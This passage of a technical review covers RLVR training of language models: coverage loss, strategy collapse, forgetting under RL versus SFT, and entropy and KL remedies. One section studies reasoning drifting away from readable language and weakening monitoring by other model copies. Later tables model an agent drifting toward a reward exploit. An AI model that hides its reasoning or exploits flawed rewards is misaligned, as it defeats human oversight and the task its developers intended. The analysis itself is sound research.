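Zhou assumes, as an idealisation, that the model ends up entirely in one mode. If w starts above some threshold, the model settles on the correct mode and pass@k rises by (1 − w)^k. If w starts below the threshold, the model settles on the incorrect mode and pass@k falls by 1 − (1 − w)^k. Suppose the threshold lies between 1% and 30%. A problem that starts at 30% then gains 70 points of pass@1 and almost nothing at k = 256, while a problem that starts at 1% loses one point of pass@1 and 92 points at k = 256. Together, the two problems produce the crossing in the first table.

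The two-mode account is about problems in the training set, but Zhou measured losses on held-out problems. The model never sampled those in training, so the losses came from updates on other problems, which is a form of interference. The account can explain these losses only if training affects the model's ability to solve a held-out problem much as it does for similar problems in the training set. Zhou also didn't track correct answers during training to see whether they become less likely before the model samples them.

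### Anchoring individual problems

Zhou's remedy, per-problem base anchoring, treats problems differently according to what the base model can do. For each training problem, a frozen copy of the base model writes eight answers. If at least one is correct, the problem gets ordinary GRPO training. If none is, the method replaces the GRPO loss with a penalty for moving away from the base model on that problem:

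$$L(x) = m(x)\,L_{\text{GRPO}}(x) + \left(1-m(x)\right)\beta_a\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

Here m(x) is 1 if the base model solved problem x and 0 otherwise, π₀ is the base model, and β_a is the strength of the anchor. About 70% of the problems had no successful answer and received the anchor. The extra answers from the base model increased the number of answers the training run had to generate by only 1%.

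Over three runs, anchoring raised average pass@1 from GRPO's 25.1% to 29.0% and average pass@256 from 68.3% to 73.0%. Zhou also ran several simpler alternatives once each.

| Version | pass@1 | pass@256 | Change on boundary problems at k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1,000 updates | 25.0% | 68.4% | −39 points |
| GRPO, stopped after 300 updates | 25.0% | 70.2% | −16 |
| KL penalty on every problem | 23.8% | 70.3% | −18 |
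| Anchor on a random 70% of problems | 22.4% | 69.7% | −24 |
| Problems without a base success left out | 26.7% | 70.5% | −12 |
| Per-problem anchoring | 28.8% | 73.2% | +2 |

The random anchor did much worse than the targeted one, so the benefit doesn't come only from training on fewer problems. However, Zhou didn't tune the alternatives, and a stronger or weaker KL penalty might have done better.

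The model did better, both on the first attempt and over many attempts, when training left out the problems that the base model had failed. Yuan and colleagues, however, got more coverage by concentrating on the problems their model failed. The results may differ because of how the two methods update the model. Yuan and colleagues' method pushes probability away from wrong answers, whereas GRPO ignores a group in which every answer is wrong and strongly reinforces a correct answer that is the only one in its group. Neither study tested the other's method, so it is unclear how a developer should treat the hardest problems.

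The studies do agree that it is better to stop training early. Zhou's model had the same pass@1 after 300 updates as after 1,000, but the extra 700 updates more than doubled the loss on boundary problems.

### When one strategy takes over

Yuan's team and Zhou describe damage that leaves pass@1 intact, but *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* reports that pass@1 eventually crashes too. On problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly with GRPO, with two of its variants (DAPO and GSPO), and with GRPO plus either of two penalties for moving away from the starting model. The researchers saw this in both model families they tested and attribute it to strategy collapse, in which a model loses all but one of its ways of solving a problem.

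They define a strategy by how answers respond to training, using the same inner product of gradients that measures interference:

$$K_{ij} = U_i \cdot U_j$$

where U_i is the gradient of answer i's log-probability with respect to the weights. Two answers belong to the same strategy if this product is positive and both have nearly the same products with all the other answers in the sample. For example, if three answers have gradients (2, 1), (2, 1.1) and (−1, 2), rewarding the first strongly raises the second, since their product is 5.1, and leaves the third where it was, since their product is zero.

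This definition does not refer to mathematics, so the researchers checked it against methods that people would recognise. Another language model labelled the solution method in correct answers to MATH-500 problems. Answers that used the same method had much larger products than answers that used different methods.

The paper's argument has three theorems. The first is that, as long as accuracy stays above zero and below 100%, GRPO and its two variants will very probably concentrate almost all of the probability for a problem on one strategy. The second sets a minimum number of strategies that a model needs for a given accuracy, roughly

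$$m\,N^{P-\gamma}$$

times a constant, where m is the number of strategies per problem at the start, N the number of test problems and P the accuracy. The correction γ is the probability that a strategy for one problem can produce the right answer to another. The researchers argue that training keeps reducing the number of strategies until it falls below this minimum, at which point accuracy has to crash.

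The third theorem shows that a KL penalty of fixed strength can't stop the best strategy from taking over if it earns enough more than the second best. The same is true of a related penalty called JS. Suppose two strategies start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the better one ends up being chosen 73% of the time, and with a weight of 0.01, 99.995% of the time. A developer who knew the gap could choose a stronger penalty, so the theorem is more a warning about weak penalties than a proof that penalties fail.

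I don't think the first two theorems together explain the crash. With 500 test problems, an accuracy of 80%, four equally likely strategies per problem and γ near zero, the lower bound in the proof is about 185 strategies. But the bound counts strategies for different problems separately, so a model with exactly one strategy per problem still has 500, well above the minimum.

The proofs also seem inconsistent about how fast the model changes. The first theorem implies that one strategy takes over in far fewer steps than there are tokens in an answer. The proof of the second theorem relies on the probability of each answer hardly changing over those steps. With the paper's learning rate of one in a million and answers of 4,096 tokens, the relative change would be on the order of 0.4%, which is too small for a strategy to grow from 25% to nearly 100%.

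Longer runs give a further reason for doubt. None of Zhou's three GRPO runs crashed in 1,000 updates, and the 11 models that Cui and colleagues trained for 2,400 steps were still improving slightly after the first 200, even as their entropy approached zero. These are too many runs without a collapse to be the occasional exceptions allowed by the first theorem of *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, which holds only with high probability. That paper's runs used 32 problems per update while Zhou's used 256, so noisier updates may have contributed to the crashes.

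The first theorem's conclusion has independent support, since d'Aliberti and colleagues also saw models settle on one solution when several were correct. But there is no independent support for the further claim that this causes accuracy to crash.

The researchers report that when they prompted models for particular methods, distinct strategies had become increasingly inaccessible. If so, the models had become less able to use those strategies, not just less likely to choose them. But the printed examples suggest other problems. On a physics question about a decaying particle, a collapsed model found the right answer early, then couldn't stop deriving it again by relativistic, classical and other routes, so it clearly had several methods available. On a question about a geometric sequence, a collapsed model worked out the correct fraction and then simplified it wrongly. Two examples can't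 settle the matter, but a model that doesn't stop will reach the limit on answer length, which alone could lower its score.

To anticipate a crash, the researchers measure how similar the gradients of a group of answers have become:

$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\left\|\sum_i v_i\right\|^2}{\sum_i \|v_i\|^2}$$

where v_i is the gradient of answer i's log-probability with respect to the network's outputs. The index is 1 when the gradients are unrelated and equals the number of answers when they are identical. In their GRPO runs it passed an alarm level of 1.013 early in training and surged before accuracy fell.

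Their remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. First, before training starts, another language model suggests four methods for each problem, and during training the model writes separate answers for each method. Second, a balancing term slows the growth of methods that are gaining probability faster than the others, relative to the starting model, and speeds up the growth of those that lag. If one of four methods has gained 2 units of log-probability and the others none, the term gives the first a share of 71% and the others just under 10% each, then pushes all four towards 25%.

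On AIME 2026, Mesh Learning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B to 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for the best of the five standard methods. Adding the suggested methods to GRPO without the balancing didn't help, so the balancing seems to matter. With 128 attempts per problem, the advantage reached 32.6 points, or about ten of the competition's 30 problems. This is a large effect, whatever the flaws in the theory. It also suggests that preserving several methods can improve a model's first attempt as well as its coverage, which neither gating nor stopping early achieved.

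### Measuring coverage

Many of these comparisons are fragile because the benchmarks are small. On 30 problems, a fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633 is a difference of one problem. Yuan and colleagues report that GRPO lowered pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 46.7%, a loss of two problems, and that gating raised it to 63.3%, three problems above the initial 53.3%.

The usual estimate of pass@k draws n answers, counts the c correct ones and calculates

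$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

When n is much larger than k, this averages over many possible sets of k answers. Yuan and colleagues drew 256 answers and reported pass@256, as did Zhou, so each problem scores 1 if any answer was right and 0 otherwise. A single lucky answer can change a problem's score, so the curves are least reliable at the largest values of k, where the inversion appears. Drawing 1,000 answers per problem would make those estimates more reliable.

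A base model that varies its guesses widely will also solve more problems by luck than a trained model that keeps repeating one wrong answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses at each problem would solve about 23% of them. Some of the coverage that RLVR removes may therefore never have involved sound reasoning. Checking the reasoning behind the correct answers would show how much.

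Gains in pass@1 can be misleading too. A strict checker accepts an answer only in the expected format, and models learn that format during training. When Yuan and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any marked box in the response, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. They attribute part of the early gain from RLVR to better presentation.

The result also depends on the sampling settings. Both studies used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and excluded the least likely tokens. A trained model is already more certain than its base model, so its answers vary less at these settings. Raising its temperature might recover some of the lost problems. Zhou predicts that this won't work once training has pushed the probability of correct answers close to zero, but doesn't test it.

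### New abilities or sharper old ones?

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a test of whether RLVR teaches a model anything or only makes it choose more reliably among things it could already do. If pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays close to or below the base model's, training has mainly redistributed probability. If the model solves problems that the base model couldn't solve with the same number of attempts, training has expanded its abilities.

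Most of the evidence from standard RLVR points to redistribution. Yue and colleagues found it across many models and algorithms. On problems that the base model almost never solved, Zhou's trained models averaged only 0.1 distinct correct solutions per problem. A plausible reason, given in the curriculum paper, is that training has no successful reasoning to reinforce if no sampled answer is correct. As its title indicates, that paper presents a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, as a way past this limit.

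Yuan and colleagues reply, correctly, that a fall in total coverage can't settle the question, since gains and losses occur together. Their best evidence for gains is the experiment that trained only on unsolved problems, because it raised total coverage above the base model's. But it did so by making wrong answers less likely, which could raise the probability of rare correct answers that the base model could already produce. Individual problems that were solved only after training are weaker evidence. A problem with no correct answers in 256 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 1.2%, so one that went from zero to five correct answers could have improved only from 1% to 2%.

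Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost every answer some probability, so any improvement is literally a redistribution of probability. But suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in 10¹¹ attempts. If training on shorter problems raised the success rate on each step to 95%, the model would solve it 7.7% of the time. The ability to solve the problem would then be new for practical purposes, even though the base model could already do each step.

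The experiments so far provide little evidence about cases like this. Yuan and colleagues and Zhou each trained seven-billion-parameter models on a single collection of mathematics problems, and tested them on problems that the base models could mostly solve within 256 attempts. A better test would use longer problems and sample the base model tens of thousands of times, which would make it easy to distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from a rate of 1 in 10¹¹.

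## Forgetting under reinforcement learning and under supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers, which narrows the model's behaviour and can make it lose solutions to the problems it trains on. Surprisingly, it often damages the model's other skills less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers, usually from people or another model.

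### Two comparisons from 2025

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some by SFT and some by reinforcement learning, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and old skills. The reinforcement learning used a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty.

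The language model's scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as it got better at the new task through reinforcement learning, but they fell under supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The fall was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss elsewhere. Larger models, with 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters, also reached high accuracy in chemistry through SFT only with a substantial loss of other skills.

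*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). The SFT models were trained on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In the table, "gain" is the improvement on the new task in percentage points and "drop" is the average loss on the other tasks, so a negative drop is an improvement.

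| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

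Later work has found the same pattern. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a family of distilled Qwen models kept almost all of their ability to follow instructions after further reinforcement learning. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved more of a Qwen model's internal circuits than SFT did, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

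### Why a model's own answers keep it close to where it started

The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reweight answers the model already gives. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time, by B 19.9% and by C 0.1%, and fails half the time. If it learns to reproduce only its correct answers, in the same proportions, the probabilities become 60%, 39.8% and 0.2%.

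The distance between two policies q and p is the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

where y runs over the possible answers. Doubling every correct answer gives a divergence of 0.69 from the starting model. No other policy that always answers correctly is closer. But if a teacher's example answers all use method C, SFT pulls the model towards using C every time, at a divergence of 6.9. Both policies get full marks on the new task, but the second has moved ten times as far.

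Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient training ends at the closest fully successful policy if each round of training fits the reweighted answers exactly or almost exactly. The proof also assumes a mathematically convenient family of policies, which neural networks generally don't form.

They compared four methods on the chemistry task to find out which part of reinforcement learning protects old skills. Two methods were on-policy, meaning they trained on the model's own answers, and two trained on answers from elsewhere. One method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Learning from wrong answers made little difference, but models trained with the on-policy methods forgot less and stayed closer to the starting model. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO and also saw little change, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

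Another of their results doesn't fit the simple explanation. They asked each starting model for five answers per prompt and used the correct ones for SFT. Training on a model's own answers should keep it closest to its starting distribution. But a small Llama model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it imitated the larger model. A plausible reason is that repeated training on a few fixed answers makes a model favour those answers, even if it wrote them itself. Collecting fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented the forgetting.

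The style of correct example answers can also do harm. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple classification model that fitting the examples' style can shift the boundary between meanings the model had already learned.

### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that a trained model's divergence from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task, predicts how much it forgets on other tasks. If so, developers could estimate forgetting without testing every old skill.

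Their cleanest evidence comes from a small network that learned to classify clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. Any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer, so many different policies were fully correct. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%.

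When the network was trained by SFT on the correct labels calculated to be closest to its existing answers, it forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that, in this task, what the network learned to output affected forgetting more than the algorithm did.

In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Other groups have found weaker relations. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across the models, methods and tasks they checked, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation. Divergence separated GRPO from SFT well but ranked SFT runs poorly. When a small Qwen model was trained on general knowledge, imitating the larger model moved it three times as far from its starting point as imitating its own answers did, but caused slightly less forgetting.

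*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though each comparison had only six results. Low divergence is therefore encouraging, but it can't replace tests of the skills a developer wants to keep.

### Supervised fine-tuning with gentler settings

The comparisons may also overstate how much forgetting SFT has to cause. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, chose training settings for their effect on old skills as well as new ones. In one test on tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced performance on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but reduced forgetting on the old ones by 9.27 points.

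They also returned to the worst case in the table above, in which Llama lost 38.5 points while learning general knowledge. With gentler settings, SFT matched GRPO on the new task and left the old skills essentially intact. This is hard to reconcile with the view that SFT causes forgetting because the model trains on answers it didn't generate.

Both earlier studies had varied the learning rate. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model still missed its target after ten passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues lowered both the learning rate and the batch size. A smaller batch size gives the model more updates from the same data, which may explain why their model still learned the task.

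The paper compared SFT mainly with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model that has seen the example answer guides the model's own attempt. Self-distillation worked well over a wider range of settings than SFT, but it also caused severe forgetting when the settings were chosen only for the best score on the new task. On-policy data therefore seems to make forgetting easier to avoid, without being necessary or sufficient for avoiding it.

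### When the new task is far from existing skills

If reinforcement learning protects old skills by reweighting existing answers, the protection should weaken when the model has no good answers to reweight.

Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the policy had two bell curves, one for the old skill and one for behaviour close to the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the second curve onto its target and left the first almost unchanged. As the researchers moved the target farther away, reinforcement learning began to damage the old skill too. When the policy had only one bell curve for both tasks, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than supervised fine-tuning did.

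An experiment with real images also supports this. In *CFA* (2026), Kumar, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network only on images of clothing, then used GRPO to teach it to tell odd digits from even ones. Its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. The network in *RL's Razor* kept far more of its accuracy on clothing, but it had already been trained on both kinds of image before the further training. Different teams ran the two experiments, so the comparison is suggestive but not controlled.

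The same researchers trained image-and-text models with two to eight billion parameters on one new domain at a time. The worst-affected benchmark lost up to 67% of its original score. Scores for counting objects in pictures fell sharply, while science and reasoning scores rose in the same runs, so the average barely changed. Picking out the worst of many benchmarks exaggerates losses somewhat, but chance is unlikely to produce one this large. Four text-only models forgot little, which agrees with the 2025 studies.

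The outcome also depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

They explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. Training on mathematics makes some strategies more common everywhere. In the limiting case they analyse, only the set S of strategies with the most support from the training problems survives. If M is the set of strategies that work on another task, the chance of choosing one that works becomes

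$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(M) = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

where π₀ is the starting model. Suppose a model facing a planning task picks three strategies 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and mathematics training favours the first two. If only the second works for planning, its share rises from 30% to 37.5% and the model improves. If only the third works, its share falls from 20% to zero.

SFT did more damage than reinforcement learning in their experiments, especially to Gemma, which got worse on every kind of task outside mathematics. They point out that the example answers came from a larger Qwen model and so suited the Qwen student better. But their SFT runs also used a learning rate 50 times that of their reinforcement learning runs, and Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that this accounts for some of the difference.

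### Other skills and other solutions

A model can keep its skills on other tasks and still solve fewer problems of the kind it trained on. These findings are compatible because the forgetting studies mostly measured average accuracy on unrelated benchmarks, not coverage on the trained task.

A model can lose much of its coverage while its KL divergence from the starting model stays small. Suppose the starting model solves a problem 1% of the time and training makes that success a thousand times rarer. The chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts falls from 92% to 0.3%. The divergence, in the direction that Shenfeld and colleagues found most predictive, is still only about 0.06, because it weights each answer by how often the starting model gave it.

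Real training also changes the proportions between correct answers, which their theorem implies should stay the same. The more common answer tends to take over. This also happens in the model of Cheng and colleagues when there is no KL penalty. In the example with methods A, B and C, a model that ends up using only A has a divergence of 1.2. It has lost two of its three solutions but is still much closer to the starting model than one that copied a teacher's method C.

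Training on answers from a GRPO run can preserve a model's other skills but leave it able to solve fewer problems of the kind it trained on. When Chen and colleagues used such answers for SFT, the new model forgot only slightly more on other tasks than the GRPO model had. But in the ordering experiment by Shen and colleagues, a Qwen model trained on GRPO answers to competition mathematics problems solved 51.9% of problems of that kind within 64 attempts when the answers were in their original order, compared with 59.4% when they were in random order.

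Cheng and colleagues counted the distinct solution methods in 16 answers per question, before and after training. The average fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Of the trained model's answers, 12.7% used a method that didn't appear in the starting model's 16. This is weak evidence of new abilities, because a method the starting model uses in 5% of its answers has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

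Coverage grew, however, on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the Qwen model had rarely solved. After training on mathematics, the model solved 51% of BoxNet problems within 1,024 attempts, up from 34%. The paper's theory allows for this, because training can also amplify a rare strategy that happens to suit another task.

### Language drift

Readable reasoning helps people check how a model reached its answer or what it plans to do. RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, so a model gets the same reward whether its reasoning is in plain English or private shorthand.

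Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, measure language drift as the average divergence of a model from human language:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here P gives the probability that a person would write a particular line of reasoning and answer to prompt x.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) provably permits unlimited drift. A policy could always give the best answer but precede it with the reasoning text a person would be least likely to write. Mixing more and more of this policy into the model never lowers the reward, while the drift grows without limit. Drift under supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has a finite limit, because the model also has to keep giving reasonable probability to the reasoning in its examples.

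The proofs assume that only the final answer earns reward, that texts have a maximum length, and that every text has a nonzero probability. Their only restriction on RLVR is that the reward never falls from one checkpoint to the next, so they show what is possible under the reward rather than what GRPO usually does. The limit for SFT can also be extremely high, particularly if the examples don't resemble human writing.

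A third theorem states that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This is too weak to support Sullivan and Koller's conclusion that developers can't keep reasoning readable without sacrificing performance. Their measure also counts a model as drifting when it stops making human mistakes. Suppose people get a problem right 90% of the time and a model gets it wrong only once in a million attempts, but the model reasons in the same words as people who reach the same answer. Its drift is about 1.06, so a cap at that level would lower the highest reachable reward by at most a millionth.

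Their experiments give better evidence that drift happens in practice. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems with RLVR and with SFT, five times each. Other language models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the guesses were less accurate after RLVR than after SFT, even when checkpoints had similar scores. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

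The researchers attribute this to how new the task was for each model. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its first answer. Llama and Gemma had solved very few and had to find new behaviour, so no policy close to the starting model would have solved them. This explanation fits the other evidence that reinforcement learning protects less against forgetting when the task is far from a model's existing skills, but it rests on one dataset and only one model that already had the skill.

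The Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR were also worse than their SFT counterparts at following the reasoning of other runs of the same model. If each run drifts differently, a second copy trained on the same task may be a poor monitor of the first.

Evidence is mixed on whether preventing drift reduces performance. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that switched between English and Chinese as it reasoned. A penalty for mixing languages improved readability but reduced performance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an earlier case in which a small model was rewarded only for accuracy, and its consistency in using the intended language fell to zero. Adding a reward for consistency restored that consistency without reducing accuracy.

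## Methods for keeping useful behaviour and what they cost

Developers can try to prevent these losses by making the agent's choices more varied, keeping its policy close to an older one, training it on stored experience, or going back to a saved copy. Most of these methods also preserve exploits, so they are less useful when the reward is flawed.

### Entropy bonuses

The oldest way to stop a policy from narrowing is to add its entropy H to the objective:

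$$J(\pi) + \beta H(\pi)$$

where J is the average reward and β sets the strength of the bonus. For a single decision, the best policy under this objective is

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b e^{r(b)/\beta}}$$

Every action keeps some probability, but that probability depends only on the action's reward, so a nonsensical action is as likely as a sensible attempt that happened to fail.

This matters a lot for a language model, which may choose among 150,000 tokens. Suppose one token earns 1 and all the others earn 0. With β = 0.05, the best policy picks the rewarded token 99.97% of the time. With β = 0.1, it picks that token only 12.8% of the time and otherwise writes nonsense. The range of settings that keep some variety without ruining the text can be very narrow.

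*What Broke & Why* describes a language model that learned to use a search engine. The model's entropy collapsed at step 30, and two later versions had the opposite problem, which the book calls an "entropy-explosion trap".

Developers can adjust β during training instead of keeping it constant. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* describes a way to do this that keeps entropy above a threshold. One threshold was 0.3657, the model's entropy on 1,000 prompts before training. This method controls the amount of randomness, but not whether that randomness produces useful alternatives.

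Cui and colleagues' methods are more selective, acting only on the few tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. Clip-Cov ignores the gradient of some of these tokens, and KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. But *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports that a seven-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers ran on to the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every answer failed, most updates had no differences in reward to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on.

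In the same study, another algorithm, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the seven-billion-parameter model trained with it still scored 71.0%. Keeping entropy high is evidently neither necessary for a good score nor enough to prevent collapse.

### Looser upper clipping

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the upper clipping limit in PPO and GRPO, usually 20%, mainly holds back rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round. The limit never restrains a token at 0.9, because it would be 1.08 and a probability cannot exceed 1. In the paper's training runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

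Their remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. The rare token's probability can then rise from 1% to 1.28% in one round. If training reinforces the token up to the limit in every round, its probability reaches 50% in 16 rounds instead of 22.

The lower limit keeps entropy up by stopping training from reducing an unsuccessful token's probability too far in one round. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can therefore raise entropy by loosening the upper limit or tightening the lower one. The DAPO researchers left the lower limit unchanged because loosening it could push some tokens' probabilities to zero.

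A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024. Leaving overlong answers out of the update raised the score to 36%, adding Clip-Higher raised it to 38%, and three further changes raised it to 50%. The two points from Clip-Higher equal about 0.6 of a problem on a 30-problem test. The order in which the researchers added the changes may also have affected how much each one seemed to contribute. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that Clip-Higher helped to retain entropy and reduced premature collapse in prolonged training.

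Looser clipping helps only with tokens that the model still samples. If the model produces a token once in a million attempts, the limit on how much that token's probability can grow hardly matters. The fourth version of the search agent in *What Broke & Why* relied on looser clipping alone, and it wasn't enough.

Higher entropy can also be a bad sign. In the *DAPO* experiments, standard GRPO weighted all answers equally regardless of length, so each token in a long answer had little weight. Training then did too little to suppress gibberish and repetition in long answers, and entropy rose along with answer length.

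### Staying close to a reference model

With a KL penalty, the objective for one decision is

$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}$$

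Solving the first equation for r(a) and substituting it into the objective gives

$$F(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. An entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference policy picks every action equally often.

Under this objective, two behaviours that earn the same reward keep their original proportions, so a model that knows two correct methods should retain both. A difference in reward changes the proportions exponentially:

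$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1 and rewards of 1 and 0, the ratio grows by a factor of about 22,000. A failing behaviour that the reference policy uses 99% of the time falls to 0.45%. The penalty slows the policy from concentrating on behaviours with slightly higher rewards, but has little effect when the difference in reward is large.

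The three-behaviour agent from the discussion of exploits shows the effect on a flawed reward. It started by idling 49% of the time, doing the job as intended 50% and using an exploit 1%, with average rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. These are the best policies under each method:

| β | Intended, KL penalty | Exploit, KL penalty | Intended, entropy bonus | Exploit, entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 93.3% | 5.1% | 26.8% | 72.7% |
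| 0.1 | 87.1% | 12.9% | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| 0.05 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.025 | 1.6% | 98.4% | 0.03% | 99.97% |

The KL penalty does much better than the entropy bonus because it discourages behaviour that was rare in the reference policy, as the exploit was. The entropy bonus does not depend on how common a behaviour used to be, and no strength of it raises the intended behaviour above 38%.

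In this example, the KL penalty gives the same figures as training the agent without a penalty and stopping at t = 1/β. The intended behaviour is most common when β is about 0.19, but a developer who tunes β for the highest average reward will keep lowering it, since the exploit earns more. Choosing β well requires a separate measure of whether the agent is doing the intended task.

### Why the penalty can't bring a behaviour back

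The usual KL penalty is averaged over the actions the agent takes, so an action it has abandoned contributes almost nothing. Suppose the reference policy used a behaviour 1% of the time. If the agent drops that behaviour and scales up the others proportionally, the divergence is only 0.01. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the penalty equals a loss of 0.001 in reward.

The training program estimates the penalty from sampled rollouts. If the agent now uses the behaviour once in a million attempts, a batch of 1,000 rollouts has a 0.1% chance of containing it, so the sampled penalty almost never directly pushes up the behaviour's probability. Calculating the penalty exactly would help little, because with β = 0.1 the upward push on the behaviour's logit is only about 0.0000009.

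If the program instead averaged over the reference policy's choices, the push would be about 0.001, a thousand times larger. Behavioural cloning, described earlier, averages this way in stored situations.

A penalty also restricts useful change. The *DAPO* researchers left it out because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Per-problem anchoring restricts useful change less because it applies the penalty to only some problems.

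Another option is to replace the reference model with the current one from time to time. *R3* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions that an earlier method, ProRL, did this during prolonged training and uncovered reasoning behaviour beyond that of the base model. But each reset also adds the agent's recent changes to the reference. If the three-behaviour agent reaches the best policy for β = 0.1 before each reset, the exploit's probability rises from 1% to 12.9%, then to 52.2%, 89.0% and 98.4%.

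### Replaying past successes

Self-imitation stores the agent's rollouts and trains it to repeat those that earned more than it now expects to earn. For a stored action a in state s with total reward R, the loss is

$$L = -\max\left(0,\ R - V(s)\right)\,\ln\pi(a \mid s)$$

where V is the agent's current estimate of the state's value. The program doesn't have to wait for the agent to try the action again, so rarity no longer delays learning.

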